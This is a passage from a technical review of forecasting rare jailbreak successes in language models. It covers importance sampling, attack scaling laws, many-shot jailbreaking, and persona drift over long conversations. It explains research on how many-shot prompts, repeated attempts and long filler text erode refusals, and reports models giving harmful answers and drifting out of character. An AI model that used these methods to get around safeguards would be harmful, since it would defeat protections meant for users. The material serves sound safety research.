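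The line's advantage over the bell curve was larger when forecasting the share of queries whose keyword probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the line and 3.7 for the bell curve. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted keywords in sampled answers, which is closer to measuring real jailbreaks. The method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would exceed a probability of 0.5 in 75% of cases.

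These results are useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but they come from extrapolations of at most about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a day's 2.5 billion messages would span more than six. The theoretical case for a Gumbel tail also rests partly on an analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training.

### Importance sampling

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the total probability of all the harmful answers a model might give, but measuring that total by sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random answers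 per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The judge may have wrongly marked some of those answers as harmful.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The researcher draws answers from a different distribution q, under which harmful ones are more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each answer by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under q. The estimate from k answers is

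(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under q. Of 500 answers from q, about 50 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time.

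Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model that complied more often, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The importance weights make the estimate correct on average, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If the altered model almost never produces one kind of harmful answer that the original gives, most samples will miss it, and the rare sample that includes it will have a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

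### Estimating failures without finding one

In an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling on the inputs with a method that does not need to find a failure. They fed random text from eight distributions to tiny models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, measured with more than 4 billion samples, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

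Both versions of importance sampling search for inputs that make the target token more likely. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often activations drawn from it would produce the target token. The better version of this method splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then recombine the parts from n samples in n² ways, which lets it estimate the probabilities of much rarer events.

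Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by the better extrapolation method. A simple bell-curve fit did little better than guessing the same value every time. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets because none of the sampled inputs triggered them. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, which may be the safer error if a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm.

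Wu and Hilton see a further reason to pursue extrapolation, which is that a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failures that the search has found. Extrapolation could in principle also reduce failures that no search can find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, showed that a method without samples can beat sampling for simple, wide networks. Those networks were untrained, so the method is still far from working on a language model.

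### Forecasting repeated attempts

Developers also need forecasts for attackers who try the same request many times. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several flaws in the straight-line fit that Hughes and colleagues used. The success rates at different numbers of attempts come from the same data, so their errors are correlated, and some rates are much noisier than others. The line may also fit a part of the curve that doesn't predict success rates at higher numbers of attempts.

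Suppose survival after N attempts is

0.99 · N^(−0.6) + 0.01 · N^(−0.1)

The first term dominates up to 100 attempts. Extending a line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts gives a prediction that 0.04% of requests will survive a million attempts. The actual figure is 0.28%, about eight times as high, because by then nearly all the survivors come from the second term.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request, much as SABER does. They also give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest requests determine the success rate when many attempts are allowed. With an average of 1 to 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 10 to 1,000 attempts for jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems. Their forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, while the straight-line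 fit sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. It is less clear how much their way of allocating attempts contributed, because its benefit was hard to isolate outside simulated data.

### Where the forecasts fail

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even small changes in wording can violate this assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. They predicted the worst case among unseen queries well, but this was a short extrapolation, from 30% of their reworded queries to the other 70%. Versions of the same request could also appear in both parts.

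Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the effect of changing the mix of prompts between testing and deployment. They told a small model to keep a password secret and used the line to predict how likely the most successful prompt was to extract it. When the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the other families, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

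The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker who learns from each answer deliberately changes that distribution by keeping the best wording and improving on it, and may find an equally risky query much sooner. Jones and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues both exclude such attacks. This is a serious gap, because attacks of this kind were far more successful than fixed disguises in Franco's tests of recent Claude models.

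The tail can also have a different cause from the part the developer sampled. In the worked example, suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to an unusual type that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. The fitted line would still predict a highest probability of 1.7%, and a better fit to the same 1,000 scores would not reveal the problem.

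Schwarzer and Niekum found that, on real user prompts marked as toxic, the fitted line underestimated the highest probability of an answer that begins with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, had overestimated more often than not, partly because fitting a line to only ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, even when the tail is straight. A tail that curves upward or a rare type of query pushes the error the other way, and these effects seem to have been stronger on the toxic prompts.

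Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its tail is easier to predict. In the password test, training on the forecast error reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. This helps with the types of query in the training data, but it can't reveal a type that nobody thought to include.

### Whether any of these methods needs a basin

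Jones and colleagues assume a tail of a particular shape, Kazdan and colleagues assume independent attempts with fixed probabilities, and importance sampling requires the probability of each sample under two distributions. None of these methods assumes a basin or a physical barrier, and the barriers in the worked example are only logarithms of probabilities.

The same is true of methods that come directly from physics. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The paper multiplied the probability of each story by exp(−λφ), where φ measures reading difficulty and λ sets how strongly to favor unusual values. Large-deviation theory uses the same exponential tilt to calculate rate functions. The tilt requires a quantity to measure, but not a landscape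 with valleys or ridges.

Liu and colleagues borrowed a method from molecular simulation that is closer to the escape model. It generates many answers in parallel and groups them by a "reaction coordinate", the chemists' term for a measure of progress from one state to another. At intervals, it pauses to copy partial answers from the less common groups, including those that seem closer to the harmful outcome, and to drop some from the crowded ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average whatever coordinate they choose. A poor choice only makes the estimate noisier, so good estimates are not evidence of a barrier.

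The theory behind the method does involve a quantity that could test for one: the probability that an answer with a given beginning will end up harmful. Tracking this probability token by token could provide the record of a crossing that Biroli's experiments lacked.

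## Many-shot jailbreaking: how examples in the prompt shift behavior

Forecasts for repeated attempts rely on a fixed success probability for each request. The examples in a many-shot prompt change that probability, so many-shot jailbreaking is a different test of the escape model.

### From 5 examples to 256

During 2023, the amount of text that leading models could read at once grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that attackers could use this space to jailbreak models with prompts containing up to several hundred invented examples of compliance. They tested these prompts with harmful requests on subjects such as weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults.

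The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The success rate on the harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the yes-or-no questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4, give the harmful answers.

The examples had to be varied, but they did not have to match the topic of the request. Examples of discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

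To track progress before any harmful answer appears, Anil and colleagues measured the probability P that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. With n examples in the prompt, it followed

−E[ln P] = C · n^(−α) + K

where E is the average over requests and examples. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor that remains however many examples there are. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With one example, a typical P is exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the exponent, so P is about 14% with 16 examples and 61% with 256.

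This formula resembles the power law for Best-of-N attacks, but it describes how the probability of an answer on one attempt depends on the prompt, not how many requests survive N attempts.

For a yes-or-no question, −ln P is the barrier. It is much higher than the barrier when the answer is longer, because even a model that is certain to comply can word its answer in many ways, each with a low probability. On the insult test, −ln P was around 100 or more, which is only weak evidence of how likely the model was to insult the user in some other wording.

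Changing the format of the examples, for instance by translating the speaker labels, changed C but hardly affected α. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a higher α and so needed fewer examples. The same kind of law held on harmless tests of trivia, logic and common sense. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a language model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If so, it may be hard to stop the attack without making models less useful.

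### Examples as evidence

One theory of in-context learning treats it as Bayesian inference. A model's training text contains many kinds of conversation, including some where an assistant refuses harmful requests and some where it complies. In this theory, the examples in a prompt are evidence of which kind the current conversation is. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a formula from this idea in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*.

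In the simplest case there are two behaviors, compliance and refusal. Before any examples, the model gives them prior probabilities ρ_c and ρ_r. Let P_c be the probability of seeing an example like those in the prompt if the assistant is the complying kind, and P_r the same probability if it is the refusing kind. By Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies the odds of compliance by P_c/P_r. After n examples that are independent and equally informative,

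ln(odds) = ln(ρ_c/ρ_r) + n · ln(P_c/P_r)

The log-odds therefore rise in a straight line. The probability of compliance is 1/(1 + exp(−ln(odds))), which traces an S-shaped curve. To get the probability of the next example, Arora and colleagues average P_c and P_r, using the updated probabilities of the two behaviors as weights:

P(next) = (ρ_c · P_c^(n+1) + ρ_r · P_r^(n+1)) / (ρ_c · P_c^n + ρ_r · P_r^n)

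In practice they also multiply n by a fitted efficiency factor, because some examples are longer or more informative than others.

Suppose compliance has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and each example is 10% more likely to come from a complying assistant. The log-odds start at −9.21 and rise by ln 1.1, or 0.095, per example. After 50 examples they are at −4.44, so the probability of compliance is 1.2%. The odds become even at

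n* = ln(ρ_r/ρ_c) / ln(P_c/P_r)

which is about 97 examples here. By 150 examples, the probability of compliance is 99.4%. While compliance is still unlikely, the barrier is almost exactly minus the log-odds, so each example lowers it by the same 0.095.

If the prior is above zero and the examples favor compliance even slightly, a long enough prompt will succeed. In practice, the model's context window limits how long the prompt can be.

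### How well the formula fits

Arora and colleagues compared their formula with the power law and two other curves. They used small models trained from scratch on artificial text from five random processes, then seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average measured probability, so 0.05 means a typical error of 5% of that average. For the "beyond the data" column, they fitted each curve to the first 5% of points and predicted the rest.

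| Formula | Artificial text, within the data | Artificial text, beyond the data | Gemma and Llama, within the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

All four formulas fit the artificial data about equally well, but the Bayesian one best predicts results for longer prompts. This advantage depends on a simplification that reduces the number of values to fit. With a different simplification, its error on longer prompts was 0.060, hardly better than the power law's, and with none it was 0.182, the worst of all. On the Gemma and Llama models, most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian inference, but do not claim to have proved that the models work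 this way.

The power law C · n^(−α) grows without limit as n approaches zero, so it cannot describe a prompt with no examples. The Bayesian formula covers this case because it starts from the prior.

For large n, with K at zero, the probability of refusal shrinks as n^(−α) under the power law but exponentially under the Bayesian formula. Averaging over requests can hide this difference. If examples carry more evidence for some requests than for others, the average of many exponential curves can look like a power law, as it does for Best-of-N attacks. A good power-law fit to averaged data is therefore weak evidence against the Bayesian account of a single request.

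A newer version of the theory gives later examples less weight. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use the formula

ln(odds) = b + γ · n^(1−α) + a · m

Here b is the prior log-odds and γ sets the strength of the examples. If α is 0, the evidence grows linearly with the number of examples, as before. If α is 0.5, doubling the total evidence takes four times as many examples. The last term describes activation steering, which adds a fixed vector of strength m to the model's internal activations and so shifts the log-odds by a constant amount.

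Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to make the persona's answer more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. These results strongly support the assumption that the effects of evidence and steering add in log-odds. The results don't test predictions for longer prompts, because the fit already included the full range of up to 128 examples. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual prompts.

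### Driven change and chance escape

In the landscape picture, the log-odds correspond to the difference in depth between the refusal and compliance valleys, relative to the noise. Each example tilts the landscape slightly further toward compliance. At n* the valleys are equally deep, and with more examples compliance is favored. This is a driven change, because the attacker alters the landscape until refusal is no longer the most likely state, whereas in a chance escape the landscape stays the same.

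The two processes would produce very different curves. The table compares the worked example with a version with α = 0.5 and a hypothetical model that has the same small chance of escaping at every example. All three reach 50% at about 97 examples.

| Examples | Driven change, equal weights | Driven change, declining weights | Chance escape at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016% | 0.08% | 3.5% |
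| 50 | 1.2% | 7% | 30% |
| 100 | 58% | 54% | 51% |
| 150 | 99.4% | 91% | 66% |
| 256 | Over 99.99% | 99.7% | 84% |

Chance escape has no threshold, so some runs escape very early and 16% have still not escaped after 256 examples. Jailbreaks of Claude 2.0 failed completely with 5 examples and succeeded consistently with 256, which looks much more like a driven change. Bigelow and colleagues could also predict the crossover points, which fits a driven change better because the time of a single chance escape is unpredictable.

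A more basic objection to applying the escape model to many-shot jailbreaking is that chance enters only when the language model writes its answer. Each answer is a new draw from the distribution shifted by the examples in the prompt, so the height of the barrier between states doesn't appear in the Bayesian formula.

A particle in a real double well, by contrast, would stay in the old valley for a while after the other one had become deeper, and it would be just as slow to return when the tilt was reversed. Physicists call this hysteresis. The Bayesian formula excludes it because the log-odds depend only on how many examples of each kind the prompt contains, not on their order. An experimenter could test this by showing a model the same mixture of refusals and compliance in opposite orders. A large difference in the model's behavior would count against the formula, but it would not be enough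 to show that a basin exists, because models may give more weight to recent text.

### Where large-deviation theory comes in

Large-deviation theory is still useful here, because it describes how quickly the evidence should accumulate. Suppose a refusing assistant would nevertheless comply with a share p of harmful requests, and the prompt shows compliance in all n exchanges. The probability that such an assistant would produce this record is exp(−n · I(1)), where I(1) = −ln p, as for a run of heads. For examples that differ in more ways than a coin flip, the average evidence per example is

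D = Σ P_c(x) · ln(P_c(x)/P_r(x))

where the sum runs over all possible examples x. This quantity, the relative entropy, does the same job as the rate function when the outcome is a whole distribution instead of a single average.

The attacker writes this improbable record instead of waiting for it to arise by chance. A refusing assistant would produce it with exponentially small probability, and the smaller that probability, the more strongly the record should count as evidence of a complying assistant.

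The calculation also shows that real models give the examples very little weight. If a refusing assistant complied with 1% of harmful requests, each example of compliance would add about 4.6 to the log-odds. Starting from a prior of 1 in 10,000, two examples would be enough to make the odds even. Claude 2.0 still refused after five. One possible reason is that text supplied by a user is poor evidence of how the assistant behaves. The formula of Arora and colleagues represents this lower weight with a fitted efficiency factor but does not explain it.

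Examples of refusal should make the attack less likely to succeed. When Anil and colleagues put some in front of a prompt with 205 harmful examples, the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%, as one would expect if the refusals were heavily outnumbered. A written warning before and after the prompt reduced the rate to 2%, so a short instruction can outweigh hundreds of examples. The Bayesian account could treat the warning as very strong evidence, but it gives no way to calculate in advance how strong.

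### Examples and repeated attempts together

Attacks that combine a many-shot prompt with Best-of-N sampling can test the two models together. If the examples raise the log-odds of success by the same amount for every request, they lower every high barrier by the same amount. The Best-of-N curve should then keep its shape and shift toward fewer attempts.

Hughes and colleagues tried this combination on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt of 100 examples. Without the examples, the attack needed 6,000 attempts to succeed on 74% of requests. With them, it needed 218, according to a table in the paper's appendix. The introduction gives 274 instead, but this is probably a mistake, because the 28-fold improvement reported there matches 218 attempts, while 274 would make it 22-fold.

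A 28-fold reduction corresponds to lowering every barrier by ln 28, or 3.3. If that shift applies to all requests, then 6,000 attempts with the examples should give the same success rate as 168,000 without them. Extrapolating the published curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 168,000 attempts as a power law gives a success rate of about 89%. The measured rate with the examples was 89.2%.

The agreement is impressive, though it is based on one model and one comparison. The altered versions also changed the text and order of the examples, so some of the improvement may come from extra variety in the prompts. The success rate of a single attempt is too noisy to determine whether it does. Adding the examples to otherwise unaltered requests raised that rate from 0.6% to 6.3%, but with 159 requests this is an increase from one success to ten.

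The experiment separates the effect of adding examples from that of repeating attempts. A hundred examples lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barriers, and repeated attempts then got past what remained. On most requests, the examples did not push the model past the crossover, since a single attempt still usually failed. If the evidence accumulated evenly, each example lowered the barrier by about 0.033, roughly a third of the value in the worked example.

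The effects of other combinations don't add as simply. Anil and colleagues found that a jailbreak based on wording made the many-shot attack more effective at every prompt length. A string optimized with GCG had a large effect without examples but a much smaller one in long prompts. They suspect that the string works only at certain positions in the text.

### Results from newer models

Tests on later models suggest that the evidence account is incomplete. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks on 80 HarmBench requests. The table shows the success rates for many-shot jailbreaking and for asking directly.

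| Model | Direct request | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50% |

Examples of compliance roughly doubled the success rate on two models, made no real difference on a third and greatly reduced it on Mistral. In the Bayesian formula, examples that favor compliance can only make compliance more likely. But the formula describes willingness to comply, and an attack counts as successful only if the answer also does what the attacker asked. Shah and colleagues found that long prompts made Mistral refuse less but also made it worse at carrying out the request, which could explain its low score.

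They also found that long, entirely harmless text can weaken refusals. They calculated that, for a fixed total number of tokens, fewer, longer prompts would succeed more often than many short ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenge the evidence account more directly in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Prompt length mattered more than content. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text had a comparable effect. A wider range of topics gave no consistent advantage, contrary to Anil and colleagues' finding. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their use of public datasets, since models may already have seen similar material in training.

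Some of these results are compatible with the Bayesian account. When Kim and colleagues filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples, the success rate was more closely related to prompt length than to the number of examples. Longer examples can carry more evidence, and Arora and colleagues found a higher efficiency factor for longer examples in their artificial data.

The effect of meaningless text is much harder to reconcile with that explanation, because such text is no evidence that the assistant complies with harmful requests. In prompts that began with a malicious instruction, success typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length, and evidence that always favors the same conclusion cannot produce that fall.

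Long prompts probably have two effects. The examples shift the odds toward compliance, and the length itself makes the model's refusals less reliable, perhaps because safety training uses mostly short conversations. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing harmful examples with harmless text of the same length. Kim and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and found that, before instruction training, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless text did not, as the evidence account predicts, and that this pattern changed only in the instruction-trained version.

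The tilt in the landscape picture therefore can't come from evidence alone, at least in these models. The change is still driven, since the attacker produces it by lengthening the prompt. But a developer who counted only harmful examples would overestimate the safety margin, because long ordinary documents could also reduce it. All these models are now well behind the frontier, so the measured rates are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

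## Persona drift in long conversations: gradual movement or sudden escape

A conversation is the best place to look for a literal escape from a metastable state because it unfolds turn by turn, unlike a many-shot prompt, which an attacker writes in advance. The model might leave its trained character suddenly, as in such an escape, or the user's messages might gradually pull it away.

### A direction for the assistant character

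Telling these cases apart requires a measure of how far a model is from its usual character. Lu and colleagues built one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per character. They kept the answers in which the model took on the role and averaged the model's activations over those answers.

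These averages varied most along a dimension with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant lay close to the reviewers and consultants. This dimension ordered the characters almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It also appeared in the version of Gemma without post-training, so post-training seems to have placed the assistant on a scale of characters that already existed. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the characters, and a model's position is the projection of its activations onto this direction.

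Three frontier models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. None of these conversations was a jailbreak attempt. During coding and writing help, the tested models stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far toward the other end. Messages that asked for bounded tasks or practical explanations kept a model in that range, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away.

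### Position and harmful answers

A model that has left the assistant range is not necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening turns in which a model played some character, and followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The model's distance from the assistant in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the rate also depended on the character, with a demon giving more harmful answers than an angel at a similar distance.

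Lu and colleagues also tested whether limiting the movement prevents harm. Their method, activation capping, replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − c, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis and c is the lowest position allowed. Activations above c stay as they are, and the method moves those below it back to c. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with c near the assistant's typical position. On jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, which had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

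This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behavior. It doesn't show how models move along the axis, because a cap would stop a chance escape and a steady pull equally well.

### What each explanation predicts

A model's persona might drift in three ways, which lead to different predictions. It might escape over a barrier by chance, or the content of the conversation might pull it steadily. It might also revert to the mean, in which case there is only one basin and the persona wanders around its usual position but keeps returning.

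| | Chance escape | Mean reversion | Steady pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of one conversation | Long stay, then an abrupt jump | Bounded wandering | Gradual movement that depends on content |
| Hazard per turn | Roughly constant | Roughly constant, and low for a distant threshold | Rises as the model nears the threshold |
| Same user messages, new random seeds | Jumps at widely different turns | Crossings at widely different turns | Crossings at about the same turn |
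| After ordinary requests resume | Model stays in the new basin | Model soon returns | Model returns if the old messages no longer pull |

Gradual movement and sudden escape can also combine. A conversation that only slightly shifts the position around which a model fluctuates can make a rare escape common.

### The wait for a rare fluctuation

The standard model of mean reversion is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The position x changes according to

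dx = −((x − m)/τ) dt + σ√(2/τ) dW

where m is the usual position, σ is the standard deviation of the fluctuations around it, and dW again stands for random knocks. The relaxation time τ is the time a displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. For a threshold z standard deviations from m, with z well above 1, the average wait is approximately

wait ≈ τ · (√(2π)/z) · exp(z²/2)

This has the same form as the Kramers formula for a particle in a valley, with a barrier of z²/2, where z is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations. The barrier is 4.5 at 3 standard deviations and 8 at 4.

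| Distance to threshold | Approximate wait | Exact wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 9 relaxation times | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 75 | 87 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1,870 | 2,020 |

If an emotional conversation moves m from 4 standard deviations away from a threshold to 3, the wait for an escape becomes about 25 times shorter. A developer who looked only at average positions might consider the shift harmless, since the average would still be well within the model's normal range.

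The formula treats time as continuous, but a conversation has separate turns. If a model's position at each turn were an independent draw from the same bell curve, it would pass 3 standard deviations about once in 740 turns and 4 standard deviations about once in 31,600. A shift of one standard deviation would then change the frequency of crossings 43-fold. Whether this figure or the formula's is more relevant depends on how much a model's position at one turn influences its position at the next.

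### Smooth averages can hide jumps

An early study of drift, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found what looks like gradual movement. Two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), such as one to always reply in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest user message with a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the instruction. The average score over 200 conversations fell steadily from round to round, and the model began to follow the other copy's instruction.

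Li and colleagues suggest that models drift because they pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation continues. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention (the weight a model gives to each piece of earlier text) going to the system prompt stayed nearly level within an answer but dropped sharply between turns. In the landscape picture, the force that holds the model in place would weaken as the conversation grows. This mechanism may not explain why models leave their default assistant character, which comes from training and doesn't need a system prompt.

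However, chance escape would also produce a smooth average. If each conversation had a 10% chance per turn of jumping to a different character, about 35% would still be in the original character after ten turns, and the average would decline smoothly even though no single conversation did. The published curves for the Assistant Axis average over 100 conversations, so they also don't show whether individual conversations drift or jump. Lu and colleagues do present individual conversations that move slowly over many turns, but these are a few examples chosen to illustrate drift, and the user's messages became more extreme as the conversations went on.

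Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next answer well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but hardly predicted the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). If each message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should predict the change. The results look more like the model takes up a position suited to each message. However, part of the high R² may reflect only the difference between therapy and coding, and successive messages in one conversation are often so alike that there is little change to predict. Predicting the position from both the latest message and the previous position would show how much the previous position matters.

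### Bounded drift with little memory

If drift reverts to a mean, it should level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues report in *Drift No More?* (2025) that it does. They measured how far a model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. In one task, the model rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made requests that conflicted with them. In another, it played a customer of a shop or an airline. The gap fluctuated without growing indefinitely, and reminders of the goal reduced it by 6% to 12% in the customer task.

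To test for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b · D

Here D is the gap from GPT-4.1. If b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and the expected change is zero when the gap is −a/b. All the fitted slopes were negative, which the paper interprets as a pull back toward an equilibrium.

But the slope should also be negative when there is no memory. An unusually high draw is likely to be followed by a lower one because most draws are lower. Independent draws would give b = −1 and an R² of about 0.5. In the rewriting task without reminders, GPT-4.1 had a slope of −0.96 and Llama 3.1 70B a slope of −1.05, both with an R² of 0.49. A slow restoring force with a relaxation time of five turns would give a slope near −0.18. The data therefore support bounded drift, but memoryless fluctuation around a fixed level explains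 them just as well.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much a model's next answer depends on its last one. They gave three open models sequences of similar questions from two sets of harmful requests and recorded whether each answer was a refusal. After a refusal, the next answer was also a refusal about 90% of the time. After a non-refusal, the next answer was also a non-refusal 67% to 70% of the time. If these probabilities stayed constant, refusals would come in runs averaging about 10 answers and non-refusals in runs averaging about 3.

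The two probabilities of staying in the same state sum to between 1.57 and 1.59; they would sum to 1 if the previous answer had no influence. The excess of about 0.58 is the fraction of a state's influence that remains after each further answer. Simhi and colleagues also found that refusals and other answers lie far apart in the models' activations, at angles of 34 to 67 degrees. They argue that this separation traps the model in its current behavior.

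Two details weaken this as evidence of a basin. First, similar questions tend to get similar answers even without memory. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B that compared answers to the same question after different histories, the sum was only 1.05 to 1.17. Shuffling the topics removed most of the persistence but not the separation in the activations. Second, the models always picked their most likely next token, so no sampling noise could have carried them over a barrier, and changes in the questions must have caused most of the transitions.

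### Hazard per turn

Survival studies record when each conversation first fails, so the hazard can be estimated directly. A rising hazard is particularly informative because if some conversations are more fragile than others, that alone would make the overall hazard fall, as it does among requests in a Best-of-N attack.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* found an accelerating hazard in tests of nine models, each of which answered factual questions and then faced up to eight challenges to a correct answer. A sudden change in meaning from one user message to the next greatly raised the risk of a wrong answer, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Total change over the conversation was associated with lower risk. The paper interprets this as models adapting, but in one of its two main analyses, conversations that last longer accumulate more change, so part of the association may simply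 reflect conversation length. The effect of sudden changes fits a driven process better than an escape over a fixed barrier.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found a different pattern in a more repetitive task, adapted from the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Models from eight families chose at each of 20 steps whether to take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. Over 84,540 runs, about 6% took the small reward at the start and 18% took it at some point, which implies an average hazard of about 0.7% per step after the start. The hazard was nearly flat for some models, while others had an early spike or two peaks.

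Chance escape predicts a nearly flat hazard here, because the situation hardly changes from step to step. But a model that chose independently at each step, with the same small chance of giving in, would also have a flat hazard. The early spikes suggest that many failures involved no escape at all, since those models chose the reward almost immediately. Taking a reward early is also very different from giving a harmful answer.

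There is less evidence on safety failures. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tracked vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters over ten turns. Its safety training delayed or prevented failures, while survival without it often dropped below 50%. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested the medical safety of GPT-4.1 mini and found that unsafe answers jumped sharply at the second turn when an attacking model adapted its messages to the answers, but leveled off when the attack used fixed templates. Because the jump coincided with a change in the attacker's messages, it isn't evidence of chance escape.

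### Conversations compared with repeated attempts

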